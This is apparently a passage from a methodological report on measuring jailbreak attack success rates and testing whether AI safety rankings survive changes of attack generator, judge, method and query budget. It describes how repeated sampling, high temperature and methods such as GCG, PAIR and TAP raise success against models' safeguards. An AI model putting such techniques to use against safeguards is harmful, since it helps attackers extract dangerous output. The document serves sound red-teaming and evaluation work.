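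Some developers now publish both the share of individual attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for attacks by an automated tool called Shade. Attempts on biological and chemical goals rarely worked, and at least one attempt worked in fewer than half of those scenarios. Attempts also rarely worked in areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, but at least one worked in most of those scenarios. The per-attempt rate alone would not have shown this difference.

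Real models don't have the same p on every goal. In Arena's test of agents, the models complied in about 15% of runs. If every request had a 15% chance of success, five runs would produce at least one success for 56% of requests, but Arena found 28.8%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over 15 models. The rest suggests that compliance was concentrated on certain requests, as it is for model B.

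### A comparison of one attempt with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their attack method with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. The reported success rates were 89% for the new method and 31% for GCG. The new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG improved a prompt over 500 steps but then sampled only one response from the target.

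Even if each attempt at a goal had only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts it produced along the way worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much of the new method's success came from having many attempts. The 49 settings control how the model chooses its words, partly through temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. They took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt,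 while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough when the attacker has 49 attempts.

In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 goals from Chu and colleagues' study with no attack at all, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the goals, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and some of the goals were harmless. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would do. It is useful only for showing how much a success rate can rise when one success in many attempts is enough.

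Both comparisons are between attack methods, but readers would make the same mistake with models if they compared one developer's single-attempt attack success rate with another's best-of-50 rate.

### Why success grows faster on some models

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the growth of success by how the per-attempt probabilities vary between goals. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After many attempts, the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved is then approximately

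c × N^(−α),

where N is the number of attempts and c is a constant that depends on α and β. The exponent α depends on how many goals have a probability close to zero. If there are many, α is small and success grows slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas imply it.)

Suppose the attack success rate after 100 attempts is 30% for model C and 40% for model D, and α is 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of attacks that have not succeeded by 10^(−0.5), or 0.32, for C and by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, for D. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates are 78% for C and 52% for D, so C no longer ranks as the safer model.

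Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between attack methods. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text of a request did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of goals and the trained model on 75%.

The formula also lets testers predict the success rate over many attempts from a smaller number. Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that any goal not achieved in 100 attempts never will be, was off by 12 points. The formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

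### Randomness in the attack and in the judge

Running the same attack again can give a different result, because the generator, the target and the judge may all involve chance. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, measured this variation with four attack methods, five open-weight targets and two judges. They also propose a stricter count, Consistency for Attack Success, under which a prompt counts as successful only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful".

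The chance that all k independent attempts succeed is p^k, so this rule favours the opposite kind of model from best-of-K counting. With k = 2, model A from the first example scores 0.25% and model B scores 5%, and A looks safer at every k. The consistent rate helps estimate whether an attacker who finds a working prompt could rely on it or pass it on to others. It is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

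Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the stricter requirement did not lower the rates. One method's ten-verdict rate was 86% at zero and 32% at the highest judge temperature. The drop therefore came from the judge giving different verdicts on repeated calls, and it doesn't measure how consistently the target models complied with the attacks.

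They found a similar effect while generating attacks. When the generator could keep a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the later ten-verdict rate rose by 12 to 30 points. Two testers could therefore report using the same method and still have prompts of very different quality.

Repeating the whole attack with a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) usually moved the rate by no more than 20 points, but by up to 50 for one combination of method and judge. The order of the combinations did not change across seeds, nor did the order of the attack methods under the stricter count. This is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because the test set seems to have been tiny. According to the main text, it had ten prompts, so each was worth ten points. An appendix gives 1,000, but the benchmark the prompts came from has only 100 harmful requests.

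Setting a target's temperature to zero doesn't always remove randomness from its answers either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave matching answers 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. If this carries over to harmful requests, an attacker who repeats a prompt gets more new chances against Sonnet than against Haiku.

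A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, so they can also give two equally safe models different scores. Suppose neither model ever gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's. After one attempt, their scores differ by less than a percentage point. After fifty independent attempts, the scores are 10% and 39%. Asking the judge for several verdicts on each apparent success would remove most of these errors if they were random, but it wouldn't help if the judge misread the same kind of answer every time.

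### Giving every attack the same number of target calls

Attack methods differ in how many times they query the target, so if testers run each at its original settings, differences in success may reflect the number of queries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that some multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often when testers limited their interactions, while others depended less on a large number of interactions.

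*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows every attack the same number of target calls, up to 100 responses per goal, including refusals. It uses this measure because every attack has to query its target, providers limit or suspend accounts that send too many suspicious requests, and testers can count calls even when a model is closed. It records calls to the generator separately.

The order of the 11 attack methods in the main results depends on how many calls each method gets. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a generator to search for better prompts, beat Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Averaged over five target models, PAIR ranked last of eight methods after one call, third after five and sixth after 100.

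He and colleagues don't rank the models, but their figures show that two models can change places here too. They report the average number of calls per goal, counting 100 calls for any goal on which the attack never succeeded. Under Best-of-N, the average was 27.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.0 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so the attack needed fewer calls on average against the larger model. Yet after 100 calls it had succeeded on 96.0% of goals for the smaller model and 93.0% for the larger one. The larger model must have looked less safe at some smaller budget and safer at 100. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark, where the final rates were 95% and 88%. These gaps are small and both models are from 2024, so the example proves only that such reversals happen.

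Even with an equal number of calls, a ranking can change with the attack method. In a test with 20 calls per goal, TAP succeeded 12% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another method, ReNeLLM, succeeded 54% of the time against Gemini and 21% against Claude.

He and colleagues also ran something close to the missing experiment on generators, though with older targets. They tested seven methods on two benchmarks, first with Qwen2.5 7B as the generator and then with Mistral 7B, keeping the judge and the budget fixed. Five targets give ten pairs for each method and benchmark, or 140 comparisons in all. Changing the generator reversed the order in 16 of them, about 11%. In only four of those reversals did the two targets differ by more than ten points under both generators, and all four came from one method, AutoDAN, on one benchmark. Some of the smaller reversals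 are probably due to chance. These results support the view that a new generator mostly preserves the order, but they also show that a large reversal is possible.

### Measuring effort in computation

Counting only target calls leaves out the work an attacker does between them. To reach a 60% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and about 17 generator calls per goal, whereas PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and about seven generator calls. Which attack is cheaper depends on the price of each kind of call.

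Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure all of this work in arithmetic operations. Producing or reading text takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the model's number of parameters and L is the length of the text. They add up the operations used by the target, the generator, the judge and any work on internal signals. Each attack can take at most ten steps, and they report success against the computation used up to each step. To reach 50% success on Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per goal, PAIR 39 trillion and a set of fixed templates 23 trillion. Ten steps of one method clearly don't use the same amount of computation as ten steps of another.

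This study does compare models, and the order of two of them changes. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL are the same small model without and with extra safety training. Their attack success rates after ten steps on HarmBench were:

| Attack method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Qwen3-4B |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | SafeRL |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | SafeRL, narrowly |

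Under PAIR, the order also depends on the attacker's computing budget. Qwen3-4B is more robust than SafeRL at small budgets but less robust at larger ones. A tester who stopped early would conclude that SafeRL's extra training had made the model easier to break with PAIR. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal under GCG to a different cause, SafeRL's training on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG doesn't use.

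Computation is a good scale for comparing attacks on one target, but it can mislead when the targets differ in size. A larger model uses more operations for every answer, so it looks harder to break even if the attack succeeds on the same attempt. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7B version, the computation that the templates needed for 50% success rose by a factor of 2.8, but their success rate after ten steps fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker who uses a hosted model doesn't pay for operations directly, and FAR.AI's dollar costs have a similar weakness because they depend on what developers charge. Outsiders also can't count the operations inside a closed model, as He and colleagues point out, which rules out this scale for most of the models at the top of public rankings.

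### Reading the whole curve

Instead of choosing one number of attempts, testers can plot the attack success rate at every number up to a limit. The start of the curve shows the danger from a single attempt, and its slope shows how much extra attempts help. If the curve levels off below 100%, more attempts of the same kind achieve little. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on a very small model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly, then leveled off at about 15%.

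Medical researchers draw similar curves for the share of patients still alive after each year. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same methods, known as survival analysis, to the time until an attack on an agent first succeeds. Survival analysis can include goals that the attacker never achieved without assuming when the attacker would have achieved them, because it records only that the attacker had not succeeded when the budget ran out.

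A model whose curve stays below another's looks safer at every number of attempts tested. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the number of attempts and is only meaningful when that number is stated. Averages such as PRISM Eval's number of attempts per success don't solve this, because they combine the part of the curve where one model does better with the part where the other does.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a curve of attack success against number of attempts depends on the generator and the judge as well as the model, and that near-identical prompts, independent variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves. Two models' curves might therefore cross under PAIR even if they never cross under Best-of-N.

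Without per-goal results or a curve of success against number of attempts, a single-attempt success rate leaves the rate over many attempts almost entirely uncertain. On Gray Swan's biological test, single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol. If attacks on Astra always worked for 2.9% of goals and never for the rest, fifty attempts would still achieve only 2.9% of goals. If every goal had the same 2.9% chance, fifty independent attempts would achieve 77%. The range for Sol is 3.3% to 81%, so either model could be safer against an attacker who keeps trying.

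## How to check that a ranking does not come from the pipeline

Suppose two teams test models A and B on the same 200 attacker goals, with the same attack method, judge and number of attempts. The first team uses generator 1 and the second uses generator 2. They record these attack success rates:

| | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 40% | 30% | B |
| Generator 2 | 25% | 35% | A |
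| Average | 32.5% | 32.5% | Neither |

If a generator could break both models equally easily, a gap of at least 10 points would arise by chance about 3.6% of the time with generator 1 and 2.9% of the time with generator 2. Both teams could therefore publish statistically significant results, with one team concluding that B is safer and the other that A is. Neither team could tell from its own data that the result depends on the generator, and testing more goals with the same generator would only make each team more confident in its result.

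### State the claim first

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims their measurements support. The first team measured how often generator 1 breaks each model. Its data support the claim that generator 1 breaks model A more often than model B, but not the claim that attackers in general do.

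Before running anything, testers should write down which attackers the claim is about, how many attempts those attackers get, what counts as harm, and the smallest gap between models that would matter to a reader. They should also say which harms they are leaving out. A ranking by attack success rate covers only harmful requests, but Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also treats innocent requests that carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, as a safety matter.

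Testers should also decide in advance what counts as a tie. Otherwise they could look at the table above, find a reason to distrust generator 2 and publish only the result for generator 1. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI evaluation bodies, lists this kind of advance commitment as best practice. It recommends that evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing.

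The plan should include the number of goals. NAAIMES recommends a power analysis, which estimates how often a test of a given size would detect a real difference. With 200 goals per model, a test would detect a true difference between 40% and 30% only about 56% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 355 goals per model. Rankings with many models also need a stricter significance threshold. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so even if all 20 were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would differ at the 5% level.

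### Run every generator against every target

In a crossed design, every generator attacks every target on the same goals and with the same budget. The two teams' combined results form a crossed design only because the teams happened to keep everything else the same. If the first team had tested only A and the second only B, they would have reported 40% for A and 35% for B, and nobody could have told how much of the gap came from the generators.

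The generators should come from different model families. Six versions of one Qwen model are likely to share strengths and gaps, so a tester learns less from them than from six unrelated generators. When a generator refuses to write an attack, testers should record the refusal as a separate outcome. They can then report the ranking twice, once with refusals counted as failed attacks and once using only the goals that every generator attempted.

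Testers who need to adjust a generator's settings should use goals other than the 200 they will report. NAAIMES calls tuning and testing on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities, and the same mistake would inflate an attack's success rate. The network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but adds that the absolute sizes matter more than the percentages. Splitting 200 goals that way would leave only 40 to 60 for the ranking. With 50 goals, the margin of error on the gap between A and B would be about 18 points.

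Each combination of generator and target needs at least two complete runs with different random seeds. An adaptive generator may find a productive idea early in one run and reuse it on many goals, which would make the 200 results not independent. With only one run each, testers can't tell whether generator 1 suits A's weaknesses or just had a lucky run. They should also alternate between targets instead of finishing A before starting B, because a hosted model or generator can change during the test.

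Later steps require a record of every attempt, including the goal, target, generator, method, seed, prompt, response and each judge's verdict. NAAIMES also recommends recording the model version, the provider and the exact code version. With this record, testers can apply a new judge or counting rule without repeating the attacks. However, in methods like PAIR, the judge's scores guide the search, so changing that judge would change the prompts and testers would have to run the attack again.

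### Score a shared sample with several judges and people

Comparing generators can't reveal a judge that is lenient towards one target. Suppose a second judge scores the same responses and agrees with the first about B, but records successes on another 6% of goals for A under both generators. A's average rises to 38.5%, and B looks safer by six points. Generator 1 still makes A look worse relative to B than generator 2 does, by the same amount as before, so comparing the generators wouldn't show a problem with either judge.

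People have to settle which judge is right. Testers can draw 25 responses that the first judge recorded as successes and 25 that it recorded as failures from each of the four combinations, and have people label all 200 without knowing which model wrote them. Since the sample has equal numbers of both verdicts and the full results don't, testers must weight the labels. For generator 1 against A, the judge recorded 80 successes and 120 failures. If people confirm 20 of the 25 sampled successes and find that 2 of the 25 sampled failures were really successes, the estimated true rate is

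(80 × 20/25 + 120 × 2/25) / 200 = 36.8%.

With 50 labels per combination, the estimate of the judge's error has a margin of about 8 points, so testers can detect a large bias in the judge but not a small one. If the judge's errors differ between targets, testers need to correct each target's score separately.

Human annotators also need relevant knowledge. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. They advise testers to report their annotators' expertise, along with the judge's instructions, version and cutoff.

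### Split the variation into parts

With a full table, testers can calculate how much each part of the pipeline contributes. In the example, both target models average 32.5%, the same as the overall average, so the target effects are zero. Generator 1 averages 35% and generator 2 averages 30%, so the generator effects are +2.5 and −2.5 points. Adding the generator 1 effect to the overall average predicts a rate of 35% for generator 1 against A. The actual rate is 40%, and the 5-point difference is the interaction, or fit, between that generator and that target.

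| | Average | Target | Generator | Interaction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1, model A | 32.5 | 0 | +2.5 | +5 | 40% |
| Generator 1, model B | 32.5 | 0 | +2.5 | −5 | 30% |
| Generator 2, model A | 32.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | 25% |
| Generator 2, model B | 32.5 | 0 | −2.5 | +5 | 35% |

Summing the squares of each column's entries lets us compare the sizes of the effects. The sum is 0 for the target effects, 25 for the generator effects and 100 for the interaction. Interaction therefore accounts for 80% of the variation in the table, and the target models on their own account for none of it.

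Chance alone is unlikely to have produced this interaction. A's lead over B in attack success shifted by 20 points, from +10 to −10. If the generators differed only in overall strength, a shift that large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

These calculations describe only two generators, but readers usually want to know what would happen with one that nobody has tried. For that, testers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for educational tests, where a student's mark depends partly on which questions came up and which examiner graded the answers. The theory treats the examiners as a sample from a larger group. For each source of error, it estimates a variance component, which is how much the marks would vary if only that source changed.

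Here the generators correspond to the examiners. The interaction is 5 points in every cell, but that understates how much fit varies, because an average of two numbers always lies close to both. With two generators and two targets, only a quarter of the variance remains after subtracting the averages, so the estimate is 4 × 5² = 100 squared points. About 11 of these come from having only 200 goals, which leaves 89 for fit, equivalent to a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The estimated variance component for the generators' overall strength is negative, which statisticians would report as zero, because the 5-point difference between the two generators' averages is no larger than fit and chance alone would produce.

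Estimates from a two-by-two table are very rough, but they become useful with six or more generators and a dozen targets. Testers can add components for the judge, the attack method and the goals in the same way. In each case, the component to watch is the interaction between that part of the pipeline and the target.

### Why more goals can't replace more generators

When testers use g generators and n goals, the variance of the measured gap between two models is

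2 × [V_fit / g + V_goal / n + V_rest / (g × n)].

V_fit is the variance of the fit between generators and targets. V_goal is the variance that arises because some goals suit one target's defences better than another's, and V_rest covers everything else, including luck on a single attempt. Adding goals shrinks V_goal and V_rest but not V_fit, so with one generator the variance can never fall below 2 × V_fit.

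The next table applies the estimates from the example. It assumes, for simplicity, that all the variation between goals falls under V_rest.

| Generators | Goals per generator | Attacks per model | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 27.7 points |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 26.2 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12.3 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 8.8 points |

Using a hundred times as many goals narrows the margin by only 1.5 points, while spreading the original 200 attacks across ten generators more than halves it.

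A tester with only one generator cannot estimate V_fit from the data, and the usual margin of error leaves it out. For the first team, that margin would be about 9 points, a third of the figure in the table.

This argument depends on what the ranking is meant to show. If a company expects attackers to use only generator 1, fit is part of what it wants to measure, and it needs more goals.

### Test whether the order survives

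A simple test is to remove each generator in turn and rank the models again. Removing generator 1 from the example puts A first, and removing generator 2 puts B first, so the order depends on which generators are included. Testers should do the same for each attack method and each judge.

Real results can fail this test even when they cover many attack methods. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average across 13 methods, but removing a single method can change which model looks safer. Without GPTFuzzer, the averages are 25.1% for Claude and 20.2% for Gemini, and without ReNeLLM they are 18.5% and 23.3%.

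Resampling, or bootstrapping, expresses the same idea as a probability. A computer draws 200 goals at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every model's results on a drawn goal together. It draws the generators in the same way, ranks the models and repeats this thousands of times. If the first team redrew only the goals, B would rank as safer in about 98% of the draws. When the computer also draws from both generators, a quarter of the draws contain only generator 1, a quarter only generator 2 and the rest both. B then ranks as safer in only about half of the draws.

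Resampling two generators still understates the uncertainty, because the resamples can never include a third. With g generators, the estimated variance between generators is only (g − 1)/g of what it should be, or half when there are two.

A tester can decide how many generators to use by working out how often they would all rank A and B in the same order by chance. If A and B were equally safe on average, and each new generator were equally likely to rank either one as safer, two generators would agree half the time, five would all agree 6.25% of the time, and six would all agree 3.1% of the time. Six unanimous generators are therefore enough to pass the usual 5% threshold, whatever the size of the gaps between A and B. Fewer may be enough if the gaps are large and consistent.

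For longer rankings, testers can calculate a rank correlation between the orders that two generators produce. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both generators put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. When He and colleagues changed the generator, 16 of 140 comparisons reversed, which gives an average tau of 0.77. But a high tau can hide the one reversal that matters to a buyer. If two generators rank ten models identically except that the top two change places, tau is still 0.96. Testers should therefore list the reversed pairs along with the correlation.

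When two models swap ranks because the attack generator changed, a tie is the accurate result to report. In the example, testers could report that A and B both average 32.5%, but that attacks from generator 1 succeed more often against A and attacks from generator 2 succeed more often against B. This detail helps developers because it suggests that the models have different weaknesses.

Tied models don't always form separate groups, because A may tie with B and B with C although A is clearly safer than C. Giving each model a range of ranks avoids this problem. A model whose rank varies from second to fifth as testers remove generators, methods and judges would be listed as "2–5".

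Testers who care about the strongest attacker should compare each model's worst result instead of its average. A's worst result is a 40% attack success rate, with generator 1, and B's is 35%, with generator 2. That 5-point difference is smaller than the margin of error, which is more than 9 points, so A and B tie on this measure too. Testers can also use the record of individual attempts to calculate the success rate of an attacker who tries both generators on every goal.

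### Add controls

Four controls help testers find out why a score is high or low.

**Plain requests.** Testers send each goal to each model in plain words, as MLCommons does to calculate its resilience gap. The plain requests should get as many attempts as the attack does. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers who count the best of many attempts show that their attack works better than repeating the unaltered request. Without that comparison, a ranking that seems to measure resistance to attacks may mostly measure how often each model complies when a plain request is repeated.

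**Harmless requests.** Testers can ask each model harmless questions on similar subjects to see whether it resists attacks by refusing everything. If A refused 4% of them and B refused 30%, a buyer would have good reason to prefer A even though they tie under attack. Testers can also have the generator rewrite the harmless questions in the style of its attacks, then send the models' answers to the judge. If the judge marks a plainly harmless answer as a successful attack, that is a false alarm, and testers can count false alarms for each target without paying for many human labels.

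Testers who update a ranking every few months can check whether the pipeline has changed by keeping a copy of an open-weight model on their own computers and attacking it again in every round. If this reference model's score rises from 30% to 42%, the generator or judge has probably changed, and the old scores no longer belong in the same table as the new ones. With 200 goals, a change of less than about 9 points could be chance, though comparing the two rounds goal by goal can detect smaller changes. A single reference model shows only that scores have shifted overall. Testers need at least two, with different weaknesses, to see whether the change has favoured some kinds of model over others.

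Keeping the copy locally matters because hosted models can change without notice. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example with less precise arithmetic or the wrong message format. Evaluators can introduce similar faults when they run a model themselves, so the network advises them to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

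**Swapped prompts.** To find out whether an adaptive generator simply wrote better prompts for one model, testers can save the prompts it wrote for A and for B, then send each set to both models as a static attack. They should rerun each set on its original target too, because the generator kept prompts that worked once and some of those successes were luck. Suppose the replay gives these rates:

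| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written against A | 40% | 25% |
| Prompts written against B | 15% | 30% |

When each model is tested on the prompts written against it, A does worse than B by 10 points. When the prompts are swapped, A does better by 10 points. The two gaps average to zero, so the models are equally weak against the two sets of prompts taken together. The prompts written against A are stronger, with an average success rate of 32.5% across the two models, compared with 22.5% for those written against B.

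A's original score may still be fair, because A's refusals may have given the generator more information about what to try next, and they would help real attackers in the same way. If the generator writes better prompts against A in every run, A has a real weakness to adaptive attacks. If the stronger set of prompts comes from A in some runs and from B in others, the gap between their scores was due to chance.

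### What published guidance covers

None of the official guidance for evaluators includes this whole procedure, partly because most of the guidance is about capabilities. NAAIMES, which builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks, explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave and the interpretation of results. Much of its advice still applies to safety rankings, including repeated trials, margins of error, full logs and judges checked against people. It also suggests using several judges as an option.

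NAAIMES separates how answers are scored from how evaluators obtain them. The scoring criteria and graders should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. OpenAI's playbook makes a similar distinction. However, the same grader may still be less accurate on some models than on others, and NAAIMES asks only for a check on a representative sample. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each target model and attack method.

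The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Another model scores 87, but the intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think it is better.

Those intervals show how much the results could vary with a different set of similar questions, but not with a different generator. Overlap between intervals is also only a rough guide to whether two models differ. In the results for generator 1, the intervals for A (33.5% to 46.9%) and B (24.1% to 36.7%) overlap, yet the gap between the models is statistically significant. Testers should calculate an interval for the gap itself.

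ISED also advises evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer of a model they test. By the same reasoning, testers should disclose when the generator or judge comes from the same family as a model they rank. The post recommends keeping jailbreak prompts out of public reports and sharing them only with developers or trusted bodies. That rules out a public version of the prompt swap, but testers could publish a table of which numbered goals each generator achieved against each target. Outsiders could then repeat the variance calculations and the removal tests without seeing the attacks.

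Wan and colleagues come closest to asking for an order test. They suggest that researchers who compare models consider reporting results under more than one judge, to check whether their conclusions hold. They don't recommend doing the same with generators, and neither does the network or the Canadian post. Neither the network nor the Canadian post recommends measuring interactions between the pipeline and the target, or reporting how often the order changes. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations, and that the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

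### A cheaper minimum

A full check is expensive. Ten models, six generators, three attack methods and 200 goals make 36,000 attacks, each of which may involve dozens of calls to the target. Testers with less money can follow the advice of France's evaluation institute, INESIA, to decide first which result would change someone's decision, then start with light tests to see whether anything is worth investigating. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice.

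For a ranking, that means checking only the pairs of models that a reader might choose between and that lie close together. A reasonable minimum for one pair is:

1. Run two generators from unrelated families against both models on the same 100 goals, which takes 400 attacks.
2. Have a second judge from another family score all the saved responses.
3. Have people label 50 responses from each model, including some on which the judges disagree.
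4. Send both models the 100 plain requests and 100 harmless ones.
5. Report a tie if either the second generator or the second judge reverses the order.

This version would catch many bad rankings, but it would often miss moderate interactions. If the true rates were those in the example, with a 20-point swing between generators, a test with 100 goals would find a significant interaction only about 57% of the time. For a 10-point swing, it would find one about 19% of the time. Testers would often still see the order reverse, but they couldn't tell whether the generators or chance had caused it.

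The minimum is also much better at showing that an order is unstable than at confirming that it is stable. Suppose attacks from generator 1 succeeded against A more often than against B by 10 percentage points, and attacks from generator 2 did so by 12 points. A 95% interval for the average gap over all such generators would still run from −2 to 24 points, because two generators are too few to estimate reliably how much the gap varies. A third generator with a gap of 11 points would narrow the interval to between 8.5 and 13.5 points.

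Fifty labels per model are too few to find a small difference between models in the judge's errors. The minimum check also uses only one attack method, so it can't detect a ranking that holds for every generator under PAIR but reverses under another method. Changing the method has reversed more rankings so far than changing the generator, so testers who can run one more set of 400 attacks should probably use a second method.
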